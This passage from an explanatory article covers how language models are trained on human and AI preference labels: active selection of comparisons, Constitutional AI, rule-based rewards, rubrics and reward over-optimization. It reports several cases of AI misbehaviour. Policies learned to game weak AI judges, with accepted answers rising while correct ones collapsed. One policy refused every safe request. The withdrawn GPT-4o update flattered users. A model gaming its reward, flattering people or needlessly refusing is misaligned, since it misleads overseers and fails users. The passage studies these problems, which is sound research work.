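A positive signal makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. The policy trains on each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance, the signals without ε are +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out. With an ε of 0.01, they become +0.21 and −0.19, so the net signal for the pair is slightly positive. The paper demonstrates the effect but doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that making a response less probable doesn't determine which others become more probable,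 so many such steps can move the policy towards text that no rater has seen.

The full method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. At Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 per human label, the labels would cost about $13,000 instead of $134,000. Earlier work on active selection had reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

Choosing comparisons accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The team tested an online version that showed the rater two of the 16 responses at random, and another version that retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels. Both did much better than offline RLHF. Developers who already collect labels in rounds, with responses from their latest model, should therefore expect a smaller saving.

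The method also uses more computing to reduce labelling. It generates about 32 responses for every label, while the baseline generates only the two needed for a comparison. Training also has to pause after each batch for the raters, roughly 310 times over 20,000 labels. These pauses are easy to arrange with an AI rater but awkward with people.

### The thousandfold projection

The paper's abstract also projects a much larger gain of 1,000 times, with one million labels used with the new method matching one billion used offline. The team ran neither experiment. Their training set had 200,000 prompts with one comparison each, so the projection goes five times beyond the data for the new method and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training.

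The figure comes from fitting the same kind of curve to the win rates of both methods:

win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

Each method has its own fitted values of a and b. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b sets how fast the share of comparisons that the policy loses shrinks as n grows. If b is 0.3, for instance, ten times as many labels halve that share. To find the gain at one million labels, the team read the win rate off the online curve at that point, found how many labels the offline curve needs to reach the same win rate, and divided that number by one million.

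The result depends heavily on the ratio between the two values of b. Going from 20,000 labels to one million is a factor of 50, so the formula implies:

gain at 1 million = gain at 20,000 × 50^(b online / b offline − 1)

The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold one is a guess about the shape of two curves. It requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain would be about 230-fold. The curve also assumes that the win rate keeps climbing towards 100%, but a 9-billion-parameter model may well stop improving before that, which would also change the comparison.

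In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback labeled every comparison in place of human raters. It scored both responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into probabilities, and chose one response at random according to those probabilities. Asghari and colleagues argue that this is a fair test because the simulator is much larger than the policy, so its choices are complex enough to resemble those of people.

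The simulator may be complex, but its choices are easier to model than those of real raters. They follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, and they are unaffected by fatigue or changing standards. They also reflect a single set of preferences, while real raters differ from one another. The same simulator calculated the win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit one of its quirks would appear to have improved. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so a bias toward the output of related models could also inflate the win rates.

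The prompts came from an internal collection, and the team say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. They describe efficient exploration as a cornerstone of the path to safe superintelligence, but they measured how quickly a policy learns to produce responses that a simulated rater prefers.

### Which pairs help the policy

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of choosing a pair and got a less favourable result for choosing the most uncertain pair. The DeepMind team had a single policy write all the candidates, but this team, based mainly at ETH Zurich, had 30 open models of very different sizes answer each prompt. An ensemble estimated a score for every response, with upper and lower bounds that reflected how much its members disagreed. The team then labelled one pair per prompt and used the finished dataset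 to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

An invented example shows how the selection rules differ. Suppose the estimated scores are 3 ± 0.5 for response A, 0 ± 0.5 for response B and 2 ± 1 for response C. The bounds give a range of plausible probabilities for each pair:

| Comparison | Lowest plausible probability | Highest plausible probability |
|---|---|---|
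| A preferred to B | 88% | 98% |
| A preferred to C | 38% | 92% |
| C preferred to B | 62% | 97% |

InfoMax, an existing rule, picks A and C, the pair with the widest range. DeltaUCB, one of the team's two new rules, picks A and B, the pair with the highest plausible probability. The other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random score for each response from within its bounds and takes the response with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. Both new rules are designed to find pairs with a large difference in quality, following the finding in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is good.

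The results below use the about 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They show the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's gain is averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model's gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
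| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen (no labels) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The team treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair instead of a random one made little difference to the reward model and clearly hurt the policy.

The two experiments used labels differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict DeepMind's. DeepMind's method uses labels mainly to improve the reward model, which then scores many other responses for the policy to learn from. In this experiment, DPO trained the policy directly on only the selected pairs. Comparing two similarly good answers may improve a reward model, but it gives a policy trained this way little to move towards or away from. Which comparisons are informative therefore depends on the training method, and a developer using DPO on a fixed dataset shouldn't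 simply pick the pairs with the highest variance.

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better policy than training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's own rule, which scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. The claim that the method needs as little as one sixth of the data is based on this result. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results of the whole dataset without active selection. The new rules also did well on three other sets of prompts and with two alternatives to DPO.

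The method saves AI labels. Qwen 3 235B, a large open model, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average was preferred. The experiments themselves saved no labelling, because the team scored every response in advance to compare so many rules. Melikidze and colleagues say that the method saves labels but not computing, because 30 models have to answer every prompt.

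This method is hardly worth using for AI labels. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 for each GPT-4o label, so avoiding 50,000 labels at that price saves $55, which could easily be less than the cost of the extra responses. At $0.67 per human label, the saving would be $33,500. The method therefore matters mainly if it also works with human raters, who make different mistakes than Qwen does, and the paper doesn't test that.

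DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and treats the larger model's answer as better. It produced the best policy under DPO without using any labels, but it did badly for reward models and with the two alternatives to DPO. On everyday tasks, much of the benefit of active selection for DPO seems to come from pairing a good answer with a bad one, which a developer can often do without paying for labels.

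### What theory guarantees

Both experiments choose among responses that models have already written. If the best response is one that the policy almost never produces, no selection rule can put it in front of a rater. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be a serious problem for online DPO, which takes its pairs straight from the current policy. They construct a case with only two possible responses, in which the starting model hardly ever gives the better one. The policy can then stay clearly worse than the best one for a number of labels that grows exponentially as the penalty for drifting, β, gets smaller:

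number of labels = ½ · e^(1 / (8β))

In the worst case, this is about 260 labels if β is 0.02, about 134,000 if β is 0.01, and about 36 billion if β is 0.005. InstructGPT used values of around 0.01 to 0.02. These figures don't necessarily apply to a starting model that sometimes produces good responses.

Their remedy adds a term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for moving away from responses sampled from the starting model. Halving the remaining error then takes roughly four times as many labels, no matter how rarely the starting model gives good responses. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the model can represent the best policy. It also assumes that no policy's probabilities differ from the starting model's by more than a fixed factor, and that the policies considered overlap enough that data from some is informative about the others.

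Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that methods of this kind can still waste labels for an exponentially long time. Xie and colleagues' method compares each new response with one from the starting model. If the starting model nearly always answers badly, the new response wins every time, and the labels can't be used to tell which of several good responses is best. A related method, which draws both responses from the current policy, can keep comparing two unfamiliar responses with each other when the open question is how they compare with a third.

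Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that the total shortfall then grows only polynomially with every quantity in the problem. But their proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, a much simpler setting than a language model's. The DeepMind rule measures uncertainty about the same two responses it shows the rater, which avoids the mismatch between what is uncertain and what is compared, but it has no similar guarantee about the shortfall.

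Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, analyse a rule based on an idea closer to DeepMind's. It picks the policy that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the information the feedback should provide. They prove that the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes the algorithm starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible environment is.

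All three proofs assume Bradley-Terry preferences, meaning that each response has a single true score and raters depart from it only at random. They don't cover raters who consistently prefer confident wrong answers. With such raters, a model would learn the wrong preference sooner if exploration were efficient.

### More information from each comparison

A developer can ask annotators to say more in each answer instead of asking them fewer questions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators read two responses to a demanding question about a long document. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong", and then chose the better response. Llama-3.1-8B, which had written the responses, revised them one disliked passage at a time. Each revision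 and the version before it form a preference pair.

The full procedure took annotators 455 seconds per item, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, because they spent most of the time reading. They disliked an average of 4.7 passages in each response, so one item produces about 10.4 pairs (4.7 for each response, plus the choice between the two) instead of one.

The team trained the same Llama model on different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the results. Their judgments give these Elo ratings:

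| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Plain choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and fully revised response | 277 | 1612 |
| Single revisions, random subset | 277 | 1620 |
| Single revisions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the last method and plain choices means that people should prefer the last method's response about 73% of the time. That estimate rests on only 263 comparisons across 40 prompts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 81%.

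The number of pairs explains little of this. Cutting the revisions from 1,303 to 277 lowered the rating by only 14 points, well within the margin of error. Counting 10.4 pairs against one therefore exaggerates the benefit. The pairs probably helped because each contained a specific correction. Two independent responses differ in many ways at once, and a plain choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered.

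Reasons attached to passages can also help explain real disagreement between raters, for example by showing that one person wanted more detail and another wanted fewer words. On 100 items that all four annotators labelled, they agreed only moderately in their plain choices, with a kappa of 0.47. More choices of the same kind would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't explain it.

However, the pairs are partly AI-made. A person identifies the fault, but the model writes the correction, and nobody checks that each revision is an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues note that some intermediate versions may be worse than the original because they mix two styles. Training on single revisions with ordinary DPO could also fail catastrophically, so the team used a variant designed for nearly identical responses.

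The low overhead may not carry over to easier tasks, where people read less before they choose. The extra work took 36 seconds. The typical crowdworker in Hosking and colleagues' study spent less than a minute and a half scoring a pair of responses, so another 36 seconds would add at least 40% to that worker's time.

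## Training one model on both kinds of feedback

Human and AI labels can be joined at four points in training, and developers often use more than one of them.

| Where the two signals meet | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled dataset | Ordinary training code works unchanged | One source can swamp the other, and changing the balance means retraining |
| Separate subjects | Each source judges what it is better at | No human labels reveal the AI rater's mistakes on its own subject |
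| Separate rewards, added together | The developer can change the balance without new labels | An AI must score every response during training |
| Successive stages | Cheap AI data can teach the basic behaviour first | Later training can undo what earlier training taught |

Pooling is the simplest method, but Lee and colleagues gained nothing from it, and most of Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures did worse than the better source alone. A source's share of the pool is also a poor guide to its influence. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe adding human safety labels to a much larger set of human comparisons about helpfulness. The safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but the first policy they trained refused every safe request in their evaluation set.

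The cause was an imbalance within that 1%. Annotators had correctly ranked refusals first for unsafe requests, but only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal ranked low. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many refusals ranked high as ranked low. The helpfulness data contained no unsafe requests, so it probably did little to correct the resulting bias toward refusal. The team fixed the problem by adding a refusal as a bad example to every safe request. A small batch of AI labels in a large human dataset could cause the same problem.

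### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, with human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, was the first large example of dividing the work by subject. Bai and colleagues started with a model that human feedback had trained to be helpful, even with harmful requests, and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest.
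2. The helpful model answered each prompt. It then criticised its answer according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt.
3. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the rewritten answers, together with the helpful model's responses to ordinary requests.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each harmful prompt. An AI rater read both along with a random principle, and the probabilities it gave to the two options became the label.
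5. The team trained one reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to score well on that reward model.

Under one of the principles, the AI labeler picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Human judgment about harm entered the training only through the principles and a few worked examples in the prompts. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes. They left out human labels on harm to show that the method worked without them, though they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harm.

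The method combines three of the four arrangements: it divides the subjects between human and AI labels, pools the labels in one reward model, and trains in stages. AI labels made up 57% of the pool. Because the reward model gave a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, it also had to learn how to weigh one against the other. No label addressed that trade-off directly, since each comparison was about only one of the two.

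Crowdworkers judged the Constitutional AI models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The result was important in 2022, but the comparison was uneven because the crowdworkers' instructions had changed. When the team collected the human labels on harm, they asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response, which favoured evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, they told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objections when both were equally harmless. The test therefore penalised the human-trained models for evasive answers that the old instructions had encouraged.

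The result is stronger evidence that AI labels are easy to update than that the AI rater judged harm better than people. Anthropic could change its principles and have the AI relabel everything, while changing the instructions for human raters would have meant collecting their labels again.

### Human labels where they exist, AI probabilities elsewhere

When people have labelled some of the comparisons on a subject and an AI rater has given probabilities for the rest, one loss can cover both:

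loss for one pair = −q · log f − (1 − q) · log(1 − f)

Here f is the probability, according to the model in training, that the first response is preferred. It can come from a reward model's scores or, under DPO, from the policy. If a person labelled the pair, q is 1 or 0. Otherwise q is the AI rater's probability. The developer averages the loss over all pairs. Ding and colleagues used the DPO version to train on the answers collected with their allocation method.

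If q is 1, this is the ordinary preference loss. If q is 0.9, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. An AI label with q closer to 0.5 makes this difference smaller.

This works as intended only if the AI rater's probabilities are calibrated to people's choices. If the rater gives a 90% probability that a person will prefer a response, but only 70% of people do, the loss makes the score difference more than twice the correct value of 0.85.

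Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked their AI rater to reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning usually committed it to one option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. A label of 99% calls for a score difference of 4.6, and the policies gave more extreme responses. The team then limited every such probability to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the difference to 0.4. This lost little information because nearly all the probabilities had been close to 0 or 1. Without written reasoning, the AI rater was reasonably well calibrated on the team's test questions, and training on its probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. The team judged these variations partly by reading the responses, so the exact limits aren't a general recommendation.

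The loss also gives every pair the same weight, so a few human labels can't outvote a consistent AI mistake. Suppose the model in training can't distinguish between the pairs in some group. It then learns an average:

learned preference = s · h + (1 − s) · a

A model trained on both kinds of feedback learns an average of human and AI preferences, weighted by the share of labels from each. Suppose the AI rater gives confident wrong answers a 90% probability of being the better response, while people choose them only 30% of the time. If people label a fifth of the pairs, the model learns to prefer the wrong answers with a probability of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 90%, or 78%. Repeating each human label four times, as Xu and colleagues did, lowers this to 60%, which still favours the wrong answers. Without repetition, people would have to label two thirds of the pairs to bring it down to 50%.

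Alternatively, the developer can use the human labels to correct the AI probabilities before training. Ding and colleagues tested a version based on prediction-powered inference, which earlier served to correct an average. In simplified form:

corrected probability = AI probability + α · (human average − AI average, on similar pairs)

Suppose the AI rater gave one response an 80% chance of being chosen in similar pairs, and people chose it 60% of the time. The gap is −20 points. With α at 0.5, half the gap is applied, so a new prediction of 80% becomes 70%. The method uses the human answers to choose α, and keeps the original probabilities if those answers don't support a change. In the team's tests, which again used a language model's answers in place of people's, the correction left the policy's average accuracy about the same but improved accuracy for the profiles whose preferences the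 policy predicted worst.

### Adding a rule to the human-trained score

A developer can also keep the two signals apart until reinforcement learning, and then add them:

total reward = score from the human-trained reward model + w · score from the AI-checked rule

Suppose the rule is that a refusal must not lecture the user. The AI grader scores a response 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

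| | Human-trained score | Rule score | Total with w = 0.5 | Total with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 1.2 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A weight of 0.5 selects A, and a weight of 1 selects B. The two tie at 0.8.

If the reward model's scores are calibrated, the weight determines how strong a human preference the rule can override. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.8 means that about 69% of raters would choose A. A weight of 1 lets the rule override any preference shared by fewer than 73% of raters. To override a preference shared by 99%, the weight would have to be about 4.6. If a different reward model produced scores twice as large for the same preferences, the same weight would have half as much effect.

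Mu and colleagues built a full version of this at OpenAI. They wanted control over details that annotators had handled badly. For example, some annotators had favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The team divided its policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response. The team then combined between 18 and 23 of these probabilities, depending on the type of request, into a weighted sum and added it to the score of a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness.

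To find the weights, they had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. One was ideal, two had flaws and one contained forbidden content, so the correct ranking was known in advance. They then minimised this loss over pairs of responses:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If B is the better response in the example above, a weight of 1 gives it a lead of 0.2 and a loss of 0.8, and the loss reaches zero at a weight of 1.8. With so few weights, fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

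The team also tried setting weights by hand, evenly spaced from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content. With these weights, only 2.9% of the policy's responses had the ideal form when it should have refused. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, compared with 76.7% for the fitted weights. The policy also refused more safe requests with the hand-set weights than with the fitted ones.

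The rules needed little human labelling. Researchers checked 518 responses by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. But the grader had to be a strong model. The largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the next largest only 74.8%.

Researchers on the team then compared three policies without knowing which was which:

| Training data and rewards | No unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
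|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| The same, plus human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| The same helpfulness labels, plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is an average that gives more weight to the lower of the two columns. The policy with rules had the higher F1 because it made far fewer needless refusals, but the policy with human safety labels was safer. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a separate moderation model passed 99.0% of responses from the policy with human safety labels, 95.9% from the policy with rules and 73.7% from the policy with neither. A developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human labels.

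The rules worked better than human safety data when both relied on a small amount of human work. When the team cut the human safety data to 518 responses, a mid-sized policy trained on it scored an F1 of 81.5, compared with 94.1 for the rules. Different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

Rules can also correct a reward model without replacing its training data. The team added rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels and reported 10% fewer needless refusals and better safety. This matters for labelling budgets because content policies change, and each change makes some old human labels wrong.

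The tests also showed that combining successive stages with added rewards helped. The full method first trained the policy on ideal AI-written responses, then applied the rules during reinforcement learning. Training on the examples alone improved safety only moderately, while using the rules alone made the policy safe but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Needless refusals also rose slightly when the team dropped the human-trained score for safety-related prompts.

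Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits behaviour that is easy to describe in rules. A rule can forbid slang in an essay, but people would still have to judge whether the essay as a whole reads well.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

The OpenAI rules apply to broad types of request. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculated the reward as a weighted share:

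rubric reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common pitfalls 0.9. A response earns the pitfall weight by avoiding the pitfall. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each kind. A response that tells the user to seek emergency care (essential) and avoids recommending leftover medicine (pitfall), but misses the other two criteria, earns 1.9 of a possible 2.9, for a reward of 0.66. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar formula with negative weights for undesirable properties, and treats the resulting reward as a proxy for quality that a policy may learn to exploit.

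Unlike OpenAI's rules, the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues supplied the whole reward, with no human-trained score beside them. People contributed by writing criteria or reference answers. The team tested how much this mattered by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that comes with rubrics written by physicians:

| How the AI judge scored responses in training | HealthBench score |
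|---|---|
| From 1 to 10, with no further guidance | 23.9% |
| From 1 to 10, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| With an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| With a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| With an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

An AI that had seen a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own, but its rubrics were worse when it hadn't seen one. A developer might therefore pay an expert to write one good answer to each prompt and have a model write the rubrics. But reference answers in this line of work sometimes come from stronger language models, so the difference between the AI's rubrics with and without an answer reflects the value of having a good answer more than the value of having a person write it.

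The HealthBench results probably overstate the benefit of rubrics, because the benchmark itself uses rubrics and the same model, GPT-4o mini, judged responses in both training and evaluation. On multiple-choice science questions, which avoid this overlap, the best rubric method beat unguided scoring by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Writing a rubric for a prompt uses human effort more efficiently than judging a single comparison, because the same criteria apply to every response that the policy writes to that prompt. In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, the policy wrote 16 responses to a prompt at a time. But the criteria don't carry over well to other prompts. Using one fixed list for all prompts gave worse results than using individual rubrics.

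Writing the criteria is therefore the expensive part. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 prompts, for which experts had prepared about 3,000 criteria. AI grading for the whole run cost about $12. But cheap grading doesn't guarantee steady improvement, even with criteria from experts. The average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. A check with a different AI judge was inconclusive.

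Existing human comparisons can also supply criteria for a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites several recent methods that derive rubrics from preference pairs or have models write them. A developer who already has human labels could derive a rubric from them, then have people check that readable rubric instead of thousands of separate choices.

### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

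A study at the Chinese company Tencent shows what can go wrong when an AI rater has no reference answer. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, had GPT-3.5 compare nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts, trained a reward model on its labels, and used the reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. For 240 new prompts, human evaluators then said which of two responses they preferred and whether each response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and effective.

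| Policy | Win rate against the starting model | Satisfactory responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 62.9% |
| Basic AI feedback | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| AI feedback with answer checks | 56.9% | 65.0% |

Basic AI feedback raised the policy's win rate but made it less reliable. A win rate measures only which of two answers evaluators prefer, so it can rise even as mistakes increase. If two answers to an arithmetic problem are both correct, evaluators tend to prefer the one with an explanation, and the policy learned to explain more. But the longer answers contained more mistakes. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the starting model gave the right line, while the trained policy quoted much of the poem and added an inaccurate description.

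The AI labels explain much of this. GPT-3.5 matched human judgment on 78% of open questions, but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the last no better than a coin toss. It tended to reward detail and style even when the answer was wrong.

The remedy was to settle correctness first. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the AI rater compared each response's final answer with a standard answer. A correct response always beat an incorrect one. Between two correct responses, the AI rater judged the reasoning, and pairs of incorrect responses were left out of the loss. Agreement with people rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice, while the labelling cost per prompt went up only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. At the ¥6.30 per pair that the paper gives for human labels, the 36 pairs for one prompt would cost about ¥227. (The paper puts this at ¥150.)

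"Hybrid" in the method's name refers to these steps, and people labelled none of the training comparisons. Human knowledge could still enter through the standard answers, which came with the datasets or had to be written in advance. Each answer, like a rubric, was used for every comparison on its prompt.

The satisfaction figures amount to 151, 140 and 156 responses out of 240, so much of the difference could be due to chance. Two other results make the decline more convincing. Satisfaction under basic AI feedback kept falling as training continued, to 54.6%. After 360 training steps, the policy trained with basic AI feedback had also dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 in its average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, while the policy with answer checks stayed at 47.3.

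The benefit of the checks is less certain. Satisfaction with mathematics answers was 25% for all three policies, despite the much better labels, and both trained policies got worse when training ran too long. The checks may have protected abilities the model already had without teaching it new ones.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's 2022 paper gives the number of comparisons from each source and includes the principles. OpenAI's 2024 paper reports that human safety data made up about 3% of the SFT data and 1% of the reward model's data. It describes its content policy as a simplified example that doesn't reflect any real one, so it explains the method but doesn't show which rules OpenAI's products follow.

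Work published in 2025 and 2026 puts more emphasis on rewards calculated with a program or a checklist. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as trained with verifiable rewards where a program can check the answer, and DR Tulu as a system that revises its rubrics while the policy trains. These descriptions identify the kind of reward but not how much human judgment went into it, since a rubric may come from an expert, from a model that has read an expert's answer, or from a model alone.

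Human preference data for commercial models is harder to study because leading companies guard it, as Lambert notes. Counts of human and AI labels would help outsiders only a little. In the OpenAI accident, 1% of the data was enough to make a policy refuse everything, and at Anthropic, changing the crowdworkers' instructions changed what counted as a good response. To tell what people contributed to a model, an outsider would also need to know which subjects they judged, what instructions they had, who wrote the rules and reference answers, and how each reward was weighted. Outsiders can't learn any of this from a system card that mentions only that a model learned from human and AI feedback.

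## What goes wrong after training, and how it shows

Developers can't judge from the reward alone whether the policy has improved, because the reward sometimes keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. It happens because the reward model or AI rater scores some bad responses too highly, and training makes those responses more common.

### Rising reward, falling quality

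To measure over-optimisation directly, people would have to judge responses from many stages of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. This 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT work labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the large model's score, or gold score, as the measure of true quality.

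They optimised with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the small reward model picks one. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α / (2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses per prompt, and choosing from more would make the result worse. The team worked out the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

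Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Using four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't. The KL penalty, which is usually used to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point, only had the same effect as stopping training early, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

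They also calculated what would happen if the reward were simply true quality plus independent random error:

expected gain in quality = gain in reward × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the error is a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of any gain in reward is a real gain in quality. Random error of this kind exaggerates progress, but it never makes quality fall as the reward rises. The falling curves therefore suggest that the errors have a pattern a policy can exploit, or that they are random but violate the calculation's assumptions, for instance by occasionally being enormous.

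The large reward model was correct by definition, so the curves reflect only mistakes made in learning from the labels, not errors that human or AI raters share.

Training without a reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't help and may have made overoptimization worse.

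Buying more labels raises the peak gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used between 600 and 300,000 preference pairs and found that the best gold score under best-of-n sampling grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. By that formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs adds about 12% less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. The exact formula is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but under either one a developer who can buy ten times as many labels for the same money should expect a modest improvement.

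An AI rater that scores responses during training can fail faster. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The only reward was an AI judge's estimate of whether the answer was correct, and the judge didn't see the right answer. These are the results for the smaller policy, which had half a billion parameters, on problems kept out of training:

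| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, this policy was at 32% after the same amount of training. The training recipe may therefore explain why it didn't improve, but not why it got so much worse with the weaker judges. Even the strongest judge in the table accepted a solution from the larger policy that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Wang doesn't call this over-optimization in Gao and colleagues' sense, because training on the reward never helped at first. The judges accepted some wrong answers from the beginning, and training made such answers more common. The policies were tiny and trained without a KL penalty,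 so larger systems may not collapse at the same speed.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

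The reward for this update combined several signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

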